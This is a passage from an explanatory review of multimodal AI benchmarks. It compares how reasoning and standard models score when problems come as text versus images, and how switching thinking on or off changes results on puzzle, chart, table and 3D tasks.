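| Colors and numbers | 48.0 → 52.0 → 89.5 | 97.0 → 95.0 → 100.0 |

o1 solved nearly all the size puzzles once it had a description, so misreading the sizes had probably caused most of its errors there. On the shape puzzles, the description made almost no difference and the rule brought its score to 100%, so its trouble was finding the pattern. In the last two categories, where o1 had its biggest leads, GPT-4o gained little from the description and a great deal from the rule.

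#### Why the hints are not pure tests of seeing

Besides correcting misreadings, a description selects only the relevant details and puts them in a useful order, which brings the model closer to the rule. It also turns visual information into text, which a language model may handle better even when it has interpreted the picture correctly. The 22 points that o1 gained from the description are therefore best treated as an upper limit on how many points it lost to perception errors. Chia and colleagues, who designed the test, likewise describe scores with hints as an optimistic upper bound.

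The second hint also contains more than a rule. For the hexagon, it points out which colored parts lie opposite each other. Extra hints sometimes lowered scores. On puzzles that combine colors and size, o1 at high effort scored 99% with the description but 94% when it also had the rule.

Toh and colleagues ran this test only on PuzzleVQA. Ghosal and colleagues had tested GPT-4V, an earlier standard model, with descriptions of seven kinds of algorithmic puzzle. Its average on these four-option questions rose from 30% to 47%. Its Clock score rose from 29% to 74%, but its Calendar score fell from 51% to 43%. For that model, at least, seeing the puzzle correctly was not enough. The result might be quite different for o1, since reasoning models do best on text tasks that require carrying out exact steps.

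### How precise the scores are

Toh and colleagues give no error bars. If we treat the 2,000 PuzzleVQA questions as a random sample, the standard error of each score is about 1 point. o1's drop from 67.3% to 66.2% with more effort could easily be due to chance, as could the 0.2-point difference between GPT-4.1 and o1 on AlgoPuzzleVQA. o1's 3.8-point gain from more effort on AlgoPuzzleVQA is about two and a half times its standard error, so it is probably real for these kinds of puzzle.

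The uncertainty is much larger when we generalize to other pattern puzzles. The 100 puzzles from each template are near copies of each other, so a model that gets one wrong will probably get many of the others wrong. Across the ten categories, o1 at high effort leads GPT-4o by an average of 19.5 points, with a standard error of about 6, so a range of two standard errors either side is roughly 7 to 32 points. o1 is very likely better at such puzzles in general, but the size of its lead depends heavily on which templates the researchers wrote.

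Both sets consist of clean, computer-drawn pictures, and the original comparison included only OpenAI models. The results may not carry over to photographs, scanned documents or other companies' models, whose vision encoders could fail on different details.

### Later scores on the same puzzles

Later studies allow a comparison with newer models, but only in the multiple-choice format. In *Vis2State*, Jin, Liu and Qian (2026) tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash with thinking turned on. They took their scores for o4-mini, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct from an updated study by Toh and colleagues.

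| Model | PuzzleVQA, multiple choice (%) | AlgoPuzzleVQA, multiple choice (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.6 | 43.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a small standard model | 59.9 | 45.0 |
| o1, high effort | 79.2 | 55.3 |
| o4-mini, high effort | 85.7 | 65.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 67.3 | 54.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 86.3 | 81.3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85.2 | 82.3 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 89.4 | 82.3 |

The newer reasoning models improved most on the algorithmic puzzles, where o1 had been weak. On Chain Link, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 97%, compared with 61% for o1. Scores on PuzzleVQA are now close to the ceiling. Liu, Jin and Li (2026), in *VisualCoding*, report that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 93.6% without tools on part of the set, slightly above the students' average on a different sample.

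These scores don't show how much of the improvement comes from reasoning, because neither study ran the same model with thinking on and off. Standard models have also improved, and Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, with only 8 billion parameters, now matches GPT-4o. GPT-5.2's low scores are also hard to interpret. Jin and colleagues list a "high" effort setting for o3 and o4-mini but none for GPT-5.2, which may have answered with little or no thinking.

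The results for at least one category in the updated study look faulty. On Map Colour, o3 scored 5% and o4-mini 3%. Guessing would give 25%, and o1 had scored 50%. Poor reasoning alone is unlikely to explain scores that far below chance. The models may have failed to finish, or given answers that matched none of the options. If o4-mini had scored 50% on these puzzles, its AlgoPuzzleVQA average would have been 68.0% instead of 65.4%.

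Both sets have been public since March 2024, so newer models may have seen the questions in training. Generating new puzzles from the templates could avoid this, but Jin and colleagues used the originals.

Perception errors remain common even in the newer models. When Jin and colleagues gave DeepSeek V4.1 Flash tools to crop the picture and measure its colors, its score rose from 82.3% to 92.1% on AlgoPuzzleVQA and from 85.2% to 92.1% on PuzzleVQA. Letting it run programs instead raised the scores less, to 90.0% and 89.5%. The researchers also classified the errors it made without tools, mostly using the same model as the judge. Perception errors were the largest group on AlgoPuzzleVQA (44%), while errors in setting up the problem or finding the rule were the largest on PuzzleVQA (also 44%).

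Colour Hue, in which the solver must work out how many swaps will restore a board of colored tiles, was one of DeepSeek's weakest puzzles at 49%. In one example, the model used the correct rule that a cycle of misplaced tiles needs one swap fewer than it has tiles. It found five misplaced tiles and answered four swaps, but it had missed a sixth because the tile's shade was so close to its neighbors'.

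## Giving the same problem as text and as an image

When Toh and colleagues described PuzzleVQA's pictures in words, they also picked out the relevant details for the models. A cleaner test gives the model the same full problem twice, once as text and once with some or all of the content as an image.

### Measuring the modality gap

The modality gap is the fall in accuracy when the same content comes as an image instead of text. If a model scores $A_{\text{text}}$ on the text version and $A_{\text{image}}$ on the image version, then

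$$\text{absolute gap} = A_{\text{text}} - A_{\text{image}} \qquad \text{relative gap} = \frac{A_{\text{text}} - A_{\text{image}}}{A_{\text{text}}}$$

The two formulas can give very different impressions of a model. *TokenSwap* (Hua, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) replaced words in MMLU's multiple-choice questions with pictures. GPT-4.1 fell from 92.5% to 76.1%, and the very small model LLaVA-OV-0.5B fell from 40.9% to 24.7%. Both lost about 16 points, but the relative gaps were 18% and 40%. Even 40% understates the small model's loss, because guessing among four options scores 25%, so the model had lost all its accuracy above chance and could hardly fall further.

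Comparing absolute gaps also shows whether the gain from reasoning carries over to images, because

$$\text{gap}_{\text{standard}} - \text{gap}_{\text{reasoning}} = \text{gain}_{\text{image}} - \text{gain}_{\text{text}}$$

where each gain is the reasoning model's score minus the standard model's. If the reasoning model has the smaller gap, reasoning added more points with images than with text.

### Replacing words with pictures

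To build their test, Hua and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash find words and phrases that a picture could show, such as "aces" or "gas tank", and generated a picture of each. They then filtered the results with the same model, which had to judge that each picture fit its sentence, answer the original question correctly, fail when the chosen words were missing, and succeed again when captions replaced the pictures. This left 1,516 questions with 6,946 pictures.

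All 42 models they tested did worse with pictures. The absolute gap averaged 10.1 points for reasoning models and 25.5 for the others.

Those averages do not isolate the effect of reasoning. Twelve of the 16 reasoning models are commercial products from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, while 22 of the other 26 are open models, many of them small or from 2024. The Qwen3-VL family gives a closer comparison, because its Instruct and Thinking versions have the same size and pre-training.

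| Model | Text (%) | Pictures (%) | Absolute gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct | 70.7 | 52.3 | 18.4 | 26% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking | 88.9 | 78.0 | 10.9 | 12% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 78.2 | 57.1 | 21.1 | 27% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 92.8 | 80.8 | 12.0 | 13% |

The Thinking versions' gaps are 7.5 and 9.1 points smaller, about half the difference between the overall averages. Thinking added 18 and 15 points on text and 26 and 24 points with pictures, but the Instruct versions also had more errors to remove with pictures. Thinking removed 62% and 67% of their errors on text and 54% and 55% with pictures. By that measure, most but not quite all of the gain carried over to pictures.

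The standard prompt told models to reply with a letter, so Hua and colleagues also asked three standard models to reason step by step. The models' scores rose on both the text and image versions, but the gap did not reliably shrink. It widened by about 3 points for Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct and narrowed by about as much for the 8B model. Hua and colleagues conclude that the reasoning models' smaller gaps probably come from their training. That seems right for these models, though the Thinking versions also trained on harder problems.

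More training compute alone seems to help less. Among open standard models, ten times as much compute was associated with a gap between text and image that was only 2.8 points smaller, and the relationship was weak.

#### How much depends on the pictures

A picture of an object never means exactly the same thing as a word. In a sample of 213 pictures, two people chose the right concept from four options 92% and 89% of the time. The wrong options were easy to rule out, which makes the pictures look clearer than they are, although Hua and colleagues call the measure conservative for that same reason. Questions had more than four pictures on average, so a few unclear pictures could make many questions unclear. The caption filter eases this concern somewhat, since Gemini 2.0 Flash could still answer every question from its own captions.

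On 376 questions, models scored 4.6 points higher with generated pictures than with pictures retrieved from a web collection. The retrieved pictures often contained distracting details.

A small gap can also come from a low text score. Gemini 3 Flash had the smallest gap, at 4.2 points, but its text score of 92.5% was below that of the older Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the researchers rebuilt the test with GPT-5-mini as the filter, Gemini 3 Flash scored 98.3% on text and its gap grew to 7.7 points. The nine models they retested stayed in the same order, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact gaps.

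### Blank images, printed words and missing images

Pictures add hundreds of tokens to a question, and the extra length alone might confuse a model. To check this, Hua and colleagues restored the original words and added blank white images the same size as the pictures. In another control, they replaced each word with an image of the printed word, which the model only had to read.

| Model | Text (%) | Text and blank images (%) | Images of printed words (%) | Pictures (%) |
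|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.4 | 98.3 | 97.6 | 92.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.5 | 92.3 | 90.6 | 76.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking | 88.9 | 89.0 | 87.6 | 78.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct | 70.7 | 71.4 | 69.0 | 52.3 |
| LLaVA-OV-7B | 71.0 | 70.2 | 31.5 | 30.1 |

Blank images changed none of the nine models' scores by more than a point. Seven models lost between 0.4 and 7.0 points with printed words and far more with pictures, so their main difficulty was recognizing what a picture stood for. The two other models, LLaVA-OV-7B and InternVL3-1B, both weak, lost nearly as much with printed words as with pictures, so they had trouble even reading the words.

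A third control gives the model the question without the image or the words the image replaced. Models can answer some questions about images from the wording alone, so their scores overstate how well they see. Suppose a standard model scores 70% with the image and 45% without it, and a reasoning model scores 80% and 60%. The reasoning model leads by 10 points with the image, but the image adds only 20 points to its score, compared with 25 for the standard model. The reasoning model leads because it is better at guessing what the image shows or ruling out options.

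MMMU-Pro, a stricter version of MMMU, leaves out questions that text-only models could answer. It also offers more answer options, and one version puts the question inside the image. Newer models may be able to answer some of the remaining questions from the text alone, so it is safer to also test the models being compared without the image.

Hua and colleagues' filter for missing words is similar, but it relied on Gemini 2.0 Flash. A stronger model could sometimes infer a missing word from the rest of the question, which would shrink its gap without any improvement in its vision. Reasoning models are probably better at this, so their gaps may be smaller partly because they guess missing words better.

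### Problems printed as images

When the whole problem is an image of text, the model doesn't need to recognize objects. In *Reading, Not Thinking*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the same questions both as ordinary text and as images of black text on a white background.

On GSM8K, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 93.6% when given the problems as text and 30.7% when given them as images. Its answers averaged 617 characters with text and 32 with images. One problem was to find how fast a hiker must walk the rest of a trail to reach a certain average speed. Given the text, the model worked through the distances and times and correctly answered 6 miles per hour. Given the image, it wrote only "12" between the answer tags.

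The model could read the problems, since it scored 94.8% when it transcribed each image and then answered its own transcript in a separate request. Adding "Please think step-by-step" to the image raised its score to 87.0%. Fine-tuning the model on its own correct text solutions, paired with images of the problems, raised its image score to 92.7%. The fine-tuning did not change the vision encoder, so the encoder must already have been supplying enough information.

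Sun and colleagues conclude that the modality gap arises mainly because image input leads models to reason less. That explains Qwen3-VL-8B's result very well, but it doesn't fit every model. InternVL3-8B's score fell from 78.0% with text to 42.5% with images, even though its answers were slightly longer with images (142 words versus 131). GPT-5.2 and InternVL3.5-8B did not score lower with images.

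The prompt also had a large effect. Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 94.9% when the question and the instructions were both in the image, but 4.5% when the instructions came as text. Pixtral-12B scored 3.8% with the whole problem as text, but 73.2% with an image that included an instruction to think step by step. The prompts included an instruction to put only the final answer between tags, which may have led some models to skip the working.

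These results seem to conflict with Hua and colleagues' finding that step-by-step prompts did not reliably reduce the gap. But Hua and colleagues' standard prompt asked for a single letter whether the problem was text or an image, so asking for steps helped with both. Qwen3-VL-8B already wrote out its steps on GSM8K when given text, so the added instruction could close much of the gap. Training a model to think before every answer should keep it from skipping steps when given an image, which may be one reason reasoning models have smaller gaps. Sun and colleagues did not test this explanation by comparing matched reasoning and standard models.

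Changing only the font of the text in an image moved some scores by up to 38 points, and a handwriting font lowered them the most. Two models got only 0.9% to 6.1% of words wrong when transcribing samples in that font, so misreading probably doesn't fully explain the drop.

Images sometimes even helped. On questions about scientific papers, GPT-5.2 scored 51.9% with the text, 70.9% with the same text printed as plain images, and 77.3% with images of the original pages. Sun and colleagues suggest that models learn real page layouts in training, but layout can explain only a small part of the gain, since most of it also appeared with the plain images.

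#### Separating reading from reasoning

The transcription test can be turned into a measurement. Lau, Nguyen and Low (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Enough*, had models answer each problem as text, as an image and from their own transcript of the image. The gap then splits into two parts:

$$A_{\text{text}} - A_{\text{image}} = \underbrace{(A_{\text{text}} - A_{\text{transcript}})}_{\text{lost in reading}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{transcript}} - A_{\text{image}})}_{\text{lost when working from the image}}$$

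On MATH-500, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 75.53% with the original text, 76.40% with its own transcript of the image, and 70.87% with the image itself. Reading the image did not lower the score here, since the model did 0.87 points better with its transcript than with the original text. Working directly from the image instead of the transcript lowered the score by 5.53 points, which leaves an overall gap of 4.66 points between text and image. Three other models showed much the same pattern, and Lau and colleagues report that differences in answer length do not explain it.

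They also point out that Qwen3-VL-8B had transcribed the problem correctly in 92% of the cases where its answer was wrong. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model transcribed 97% of all the problems correctly, including many that were too hard for it. Misreading was rare but did harm, since the model failed 11 of the 16 problems it misread (69%), compared with 27% of the rest.

Newer models still have a gap, especially on harder questions.

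| Model | MATH-500, text → image (%) | GPQA Diamond, text → image (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 96.7 → 94.0 | 76.1 → 66.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 97.0 → 94.2 | 73.9 → 65.6 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 95.9 → 93.8 | 82.0 → 77.8 |

Scores fell by an average of 2.5 points on MATH-500 and 7.5 points on GPQA Diamond when the problems were given as images instead of text. These scores don't separate reading errors from reasoning errors, and GPQA's chemical names and formulas may be harder to read than MATH-500's problems. The text scores on GPQA Diamond are also lower than o3's from 2025, so the models may have had a small reasoning budget. The gap could be different at high reasoning effort.

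Lau and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train models on images of problems that the models had solved only as text. Qwen3-VL-8B's score on the MATH-500 images rose from 70.9% to 82.4%. Training on text versions of the same problems raised that score to 79.3%, so most of the improvement seems to come from better general reasoning. A gap between text and images may remain even though the image score after training is higher than the model's original text score of 75.5%, because the training probably raised the text score too.

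### Copying a grid exactly

The largest gap comes from puzzles made of colored squares. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested models on ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles about 16 simple concepts such as "inside and outside". Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver must find the rule and apply it to a new grid.

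In the text version, each square's color is given as a digit. In the image version, the model sees the colored grids but still has to answer in digits. An answer counts as correct only if every square is right. The reasoning models in the table ran at medium effort or with a roughly equivalent token budget.

| Model | Text (%) | Image (%) | Text, with Python (%) | Image, with Python (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
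| o3 | 77.1 | 5.6 | 75.6 | 29.2 |
| o4-mini | 70.8 | 8.1 | 77.7 | 25.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 4.2 | 60.4 | 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2 | 5.2 | 55.0 | 6.9 |
| GPT-4o, a standard model | 14.6 | 0.0 | 8.3 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a standard model | 9.2 | 0.0 | – | – |
| Llama 4 Scout, a standard model | 6.7 | 0.0 | – | – |

Human participants scored 73%. They saw the puzzles as images and drew their answers in an editor, so o3's 77.1% on text does not show that it beats people at the same task.

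o3 led GPT-4o by 62.5 points on text and only 5.6 on images. Its absolute gap was also far larger, at 71.5 points compared with 14.6, which is the opposite of the pattern Hua and colleagues found. But GPT-4o had only 14.6 points to lose and lost them all. The relative gaps are 93% for o3 and 100% for GPT-4o. Not every zero comes from poor vision, either. Qwen2.5-VL-72B almost never returned an answer in the required format when it was given images.

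More reasoning effort did not help o3 with images unless it could also use Python. Without Python, it scored 6.7% at low effort and 5.6% at medium effort, a difference of about five puzzles. With Python, its score rose from 18.1% to 29.2%. It used the extra effort mainly to run more code, often with software that can measure an image.

#### Performance and competence

Beger and colleagues distinguish performance, the score on a test, from competence, the ability the test is meant to measure. They asked each model to state its rule along with its answer, then sorted the rules by hand. An "intended" rule used the concept the puzzle was about, an "unintended" rule fit the examples in some other way, and an incorrect rule did not fit them.

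One puzzle requires removing the top and bottom objects. Given the text version, Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size, then by the digits that represented their colors, and removing the first two. This rule worked on the examples, but the digits were arbitrary labels, and it gave the wrong answer on the new grid.

When o3 received the problems as text and could use Python, about 27% of its correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule. The figure for humans was about 7%, or 9% excluding rules the researchers could not classify. Beger and colleagues therefore argue that accuracy on text overstates the models' grasp of the concepts.

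With images, accuracy instead understated how often the models found the intended rule. o3 stated the rule for 40.0% of the puzzles but produced the right grid for only 29.2%, even with Python. The figures were 23.5% and 5.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 14.4% and 6.9% for Claude Sonnet 4. The models often found the rule but got the grid size, an object's position or a color wrong.

A model may state a different rule from the one it used, but in more than 90% of the cases examined, the stated rule matched the grid the model produced. Sorting the rules into categories also required judgment, and pairs of annotators agreed on about 85% of a sample. When the models repeated 48 puzzles three times, their rules fell into the same category every time in only about 55% of cases. The totals are more reliable than the category assigned for any single puzzle.

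Whether text scores overstate ability depends on what the test is for. An unintended rule that fits every example is a valid solution to the puzzle as given. People might also use such shortcuts if they saw digits instead of colors, but nobody has tested this on ConceptARC. A small experiment with GPT-5.2 suggests that the digits matter. When researchers replaced them with symbols such as "?" and "&", the model's score on the original ARC-AGI puzzles fell by about 14 points in each of two runs. They attribute the drop to training on puzzles written in digits. Rows of punctuation may also be harder for a language model to process, but in either case the text score depends on an arbitrary choice of characters to represent the colors.

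### Why the gaps differ so much

The image versions of these tests demand different things from a model.

| Test | What the model must get from the image | Example, text → image (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU with pictures | The names of about five objects or scenes | Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, 92.8 → 80.8 |
| GPQA Diamond printed as images | The words and symbols of a question | Gemini 3.6 Flash, 82.0 → 77.8 |
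| ConceptARC | The color and position of every square in several grids | o3, 77.1 → 5.6 |

A model can name a gas tank in a picture without knowing exactly where it is, and it can often work out a misread letter from the rest of the word. A grid has no such redundancy, so the model has to read every square correctly. If it gets each square right with probability 0.97, independently of the others, it gets a whole 10 × 10 grid right only $0.97^{100} \approx 5\%$ of the time. At 0.99, this rises to 37%. A model that scores near 5% may therefore still read most squares correctly.

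Results for individual concepts support this explanation. Counting puzzles usually need only a small grid as the answer, and o3 with images and Python solved 53% of them, compared with 61% for humans. Puzzles about removing stray squares require reproducing the rest of the grid, and o3 solved 23% of those, compared with 89% for humans.

The gap is also much smaller if we score the rules instead of the grids. Beger and colleagues' figures imply that o3, without Python, stated the intended rule for about 55% of the puzzles as text and 30% as images, a gap of 24 points, compared with 71.5 for the grids. If we count every rule that fits the examples, the gap is about 47 points, because the digits offered shortcuts that the colored squares did not. Much of the drop on images thus came from trouble reading and reproducing the grids, but o3 was also worse at finding the rules.

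The gap between a model's text and image scores for one kind of image may not predict its gap for another. Hua and colleagues compared their results for eight standard models with the models' results on SEAM, a test that presents chess positions, molecules, music and graphs in both written and visual notation. Models that scored well on one test tended to score well on the other, but the correlation between their gaps was almost exactly zero. InternVL2.5-8B scored 37 points lower when pictures replaced words in MMLU, but slightly higher on SEAM's images than on SEAM's text.

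## Switching thinking on and off on visual tests

The modality gap varies widely between kinds of images, so the benefit of thinking may vary too. The direct way to test this is to give a model the same images and questions with thinking on and then off.

Much of the evidence comes from Qwen3-VL, because Alibaba released an Instruct and a Thinking version at each of six sizes, from 2 billion to 235 billion parameters. The two versions at each size are separate checkpoints, so part of any difference between them may come from their fine-tuning data. A few other comparisons use models that can run with or without thinking.

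### Scores by kind of task

The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* gives scores for both versions on dozens of tests. MathVision has competition math problems with figures, and LogicVista has logic problems shown as pictures. CharXiv has descriptive questions, which only require reading a chart from a scientific paper, and reasoning questions, which require working something out from the chart. RealWorldQA uses everyday photographs. BLINK tests basic perception, such as judging which of two points is nearer to the camera, and OCRBench tests reading text in images.

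Three other studies use different kinds of images. *WildTableBench* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) contains 928 questions about 402 screenshots, scans and photographs of tables collected from the web. *Visual Room 2.0* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 350 illustrated posts from Reddit. Each post comes with three questions about perception, such as what objects it shows, and three about what the paper calls cognition, such as whether the post is sarcastic or what someone intends. In an October 2026 study of 3D objects, models saw two views of a shape made of 10 to 15 cubes and answered questions such as how many cubes or colors it had.

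| Task | Models | Thinking off (%) | Thinking on (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with figures (MathVision) | Qwen3-VL-8B | 53.9 | 62.7 | +8.8 |
| Logic problems (LogicVista) | Qwen3-VL-8B | 55.3 | 65.1 | +9.8 |
| College subjects (MMMU) | Qwen3-VL-8B | 69.6 | 74.1 | +4.5 |
| Charts, reasoning questions (CharXiv) | Qwen3-VL-8B | 46.4 | 53.0 | +6.6 |
| Charts, descriptive questions (CharXiv) | Qwen3-VL-8B | 83.0 | 85.9 | +2.9 |
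| Everyday photographs (RealWorldQA) | Qwen3-VL-8B | 71.5 | 73.5 | +2.0 |
| Basic perception (BLINK) | Qwen3-VL-8B | 69.1 | 64.7 | −4.4 |
| Reading text (OCRBench) | Qwen3-VL-8B | 89.6 | 81.9 | −7.7 |
| Tables from the web (WildTableBench) | Qwen3-VL-8B | 9.9 | 14.7 | +4.8 |
| Tables from the web (WildTableBench) | Kimi K2.5 | 34.5 | 49.9 | +15.4 |
| Reddit posts, perception (Visual Room 2.0) | Qwen3-VL, mean of four sizes | – | – | −1.6 |
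| Reddit posts, cognition (Visual Room 2.0) | Qwen3-VL, mean of four sizes | – | – | −0.5 |
| 3D objects, number of colors | Mean of 12 open models | 27.1 | 41.0 | +13.9 |
| 3D objects, number of cubes | Mean of 12 open models | 29.2 | 20.2 | −8.9 |
| 3D objects, all 13 tasks | Mean of 12 open models | 38.5 | 39.4 | +0.9 |

Li and colleagues give only the changes in score for Visual Room 2.0. Kimi K2.5's score with thinking off is its score with thinking on minus the gain Huang and colleagues report.

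### Working something out and reading what is there

CharXiv gives the clearest contrast because its reasoning and descriptive questions are about the same charts. At all six sizes of Qwen3-VL, the Thinking version gained more on reasoning questions than on descriptive questions. The gains on reasoning questions ranged from 2.4 to 10.6 points. On descriptive questions, scores for the four models with 8 billion or more parameters changed by −0.3 to +2.9 points.

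The Thinking versions also did better on MathVision at every size, and they scored 6 to 12 points higher on LogicVista at the five sizes from 4 billion parameters up. They did worse at every size on OCRBench, by 4.0 to 7.7 points, and on ODinW-13, a test of drawing boxes around named objects, by 4.8 to 8.8 points.

Thinking doesn't make every model worse at reading. In the same report, two of the three commercial models scored higher on OCRBench with more thinking. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 1.4 points higher with thinking on, and GPT-5 scored 2.3 points higher at high effort than at minimal effort. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.6 points lower with full thinking than with a budget of 128 tokens. The consistent loss in Qwen3-VL may therefore come from how Alibaba trained the two versions. Perhaps the Instruct version had more practice at transcribing text.

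The commercial models also gained on VLMs Are Blind, a test that uses simple drawings for tasks such as counting how many times two lines cross. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 7.6 points, Claude Opus 4.1 gained 5.6 and GPT-5 gained 27.1, while the largest Qwen3-VL lost 0.9. GPT-5's gain partly reflects its weak minimal setting, which also scored only 43.0% on a visual mathematics test where high effort scored 84.1%. Still, thinking can evidently help with some simple visual tasks, perhaps because a model can count crossings one at a time.

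On V*, which tests small details in large photographs, the largest Instruct model in the report scored 93.7% and the largest Thinking model scored 85.9%. The Instruct model used image tools on this test and the Thinking model did not, so the gap is not strong evidence against thinking.

#### Perception and sarcasm in Reddit posts

In Visual Room 2.0, switching from the standard to the Thinking version of Qwen3-VL changed perception scores by +1.6 points at 2 billion parameters, −5.3 at 4 billion, −0.4 at 8 billion and −2.4 at 32 billion. Cognition scores changed by −1.8, +0.2, +0.3 and −0.5 points at the same sizes. Li and colleagues conclude that explicit reasoning has limited benefit and may make perception less stable.

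The cognition result is fairly convincing because all four changes are small and not all in the same direction. It also agrees with the text tests of theory of mind, where reasoning models had no consistent advantage on questions about beliefs and feelings.

The scoring method weakens the perception result. One of the three perception questions asks for a written description of the scene. A description counts as correct if it is similar enough to a reference of at most 50 words, which Claude 4 drafted and people checked. Half of the similarity score comes from software that compares sentences and half from Claude 4's rating. A model can therefore lose points for describing a picture accurately but in a different style from the reference.

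The scores for OpenAI's models suggest that this matters. o1 scored 2.5 and 3.5 points higher than GPT-4V, the older standard model, on the two multiple-choice perception questions, but 7.5 points lower on the written description. If the Thinking versions of Qwen3-VL also wrote descriptions in a different style, their average loss of 1.6 points may be largely unrelated to how well they perceived the images. Li and colleagues do not report the change for each question.

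### Finding a cell in a table

On WildTableBench, which tests models on tables from the web, Gemini 3 Pro scored 67.9% and every other model scored below 50%. GPT-4o scored 5.7% and o3 scored 14.8%, so o3 made only about 10% fewer errors than GPT-4o.

Thinking helped the larger open models much more. The thinking version of the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL scored 34.7%, compared with 25.2% for the Instruct version, even though the prompt also told the Instruct version to work step by step. Kimi K2.5 gained 15.4 points when Huang and colleagues turned its thinking on. Different fine-tuning data can't explain that gain, since both scores come from the same model.

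The detailed scores for the largest Qwen3-VL show which parts of the work improved.

| What the question asks for | Instruct (%) | Thinking (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a row or column | 23.3 | 26.7 | +3.4 |
| Give the value at an address such as G11 | 28.6 | 46.9 | +18.3 |
| Write a spreadsheet formula for some cells | 13.9 | 38.9 | +25.0 |
| Calculate or rank values | 26.6 | 33.5 | +6.9 |
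| Recalculate after an imagined change | 21.3 | 39.3 | +18.0 |
| Use the colors of cells | 21.7 | 26.7 | +5.0 |

Copying cells is mostly reading, and the Thinking version got only one more question right out of 30. To find cell G11, a model must also count columns and rows, which it can do in writing, and the Thinking version got 9 more questions right out of 49. The samples are small, but the results agree with those from CharXiv. A task that seems to require only perception can include steps that thinking can help with.

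But thinking did not remove the main source of error. In nearly all the models whose mistakes Huang and colleagues classified, most errors came from choosing the wrong cell or misreading the right one, not from faulty reasoning afterward.

### 3D objects and token limits

In the study of 3D objects, thinking raised accuracy by an average of 0.9 points, but the effect varied widely by task. Accuracy rose by 13.9 points on counting colors and by 13.8 on deciding whether an object would fit in a box. It fell by 8.9 points on counting cubes and by 7.4 on counting the levels visible in an object.

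Thinking made almost no difference on the task where models trailed people most, which was giving the exact number of cubes of every color. People were right 93.3% of the time. The 12 open models averaged 0.7% with thinking off and 1.0% with it on, and the best model in the study reached 7.2%.

These runs limited thinking to 1,024 tokens, and many chains of thought hit the limit. The prompts also differed, since only the "on" prompt suggested how to break the task into steps. The average of 0.9 points is therefore a poor estimate of how much thinking can help on 3D tasks.

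The researchers repeated three tasks with larger limits, using Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B. The table shows the average of the two models.

| Task | Thinking off (%) | 1,024 tokens (%) | 2,048 tokens (%) | 4,096 tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count the colors | 49.0 | 56.7 | 59.2 | 58.6 |
| Count the cubes | 37.4 | 20.7 | 20.3 | 19.8 |
| Pick the view that doesn't match the object | 51.5 | 49.6 | 45.9 | 45.8 |

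On counting cubes, the loss at 4,096 tokens was 17.6 points (95% interval 9.4 to 25.7), so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Quadrupling the limit from 1,024 tokens did not reduce the loss, which suggests that the lower limit was not its only cause.

But 4,096 tokens is still a low limit for a reasoning model, as Qwen3-32B's many unfinished answers on GPQA showed. To show that thinking itself makes models worse at counting cubes, the study would need runs in which nearly all the chains finish. Its evidence that thinking helps models count colors is stronger, because the benefit appeared despite the low limit.

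### Humanity's First Exam

The tests so far mostly measure how often a model gets a question right in one attempt. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures whether models get easy questions right every time. Researchers at Google published it in November 2026 with results for 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

The test has 544 questions in 136 families. Each family has an original question and three variants that change details such as the names, the order of the clauses or the layout of the picture. One family shows words in colored letters and asks for the colors of certain letters, such as every vowel. The questions in 79 families come with images, and those in the other 57 are text only.

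Four people tried each original question without tools, and the researchers kept that question's family only if at least three answered correctly. On the remaining questions, people were right 90.8% of the time and typically took about a minute.

#### How pass^k works

Each model answered each question six times. If $c$ of $n$ attempts are right, the chance that $k$ attempts picked from them at random are all right is

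$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k} \bigg/ \binom{n}{k}$$

and it is zero if $c$ is less than $k$. Suppose a model is right in five of six attempts. Its pass@1 is 83% and its pass@4 is 100%, because any group of four includes a right answer. Its pass^4 is only 5/15, or 33%, because 10 of the 15 possible groups of four include the wrong answer.

For a whole family, Kelly and colleagues multiply the pass^4 of its four questions:

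$$\text{family pass}^4 = \prod_{j=1}^{4} \text{pass}^4_j$$

If a model attempts each of the four questions in a family six times, one wrong answer in the 24 attempts lowers its score for the family from 100% to 33%.

Family pass^4 makes small differences in pass@1 look large. GPT-6.2 Astra had a pass@1 of 97.8% and Claude Opus 5.5 had 91.2%, but their family pass^4 scores were 92.4% and 63.0%. Family pass^4 suits someone who wants to run a task thousands of times without checking the results, while pass@1 suits someone who asks a single question.

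#### Low and high effort

Kelly and colleagues ran all 18 models at low effort and at the highest effort they tested. The table shows family pass^4 for seven of them. The second column gives the average number of thinking tokens, which each company counts differently.

| Model | Thinking tokens, low → high | All families (%) | Mathematics and symbols (%) | Vision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 14 → 204 | 74.3 → 92.4 | 57.2 → 98.3 | 83.7 → 90.2 |
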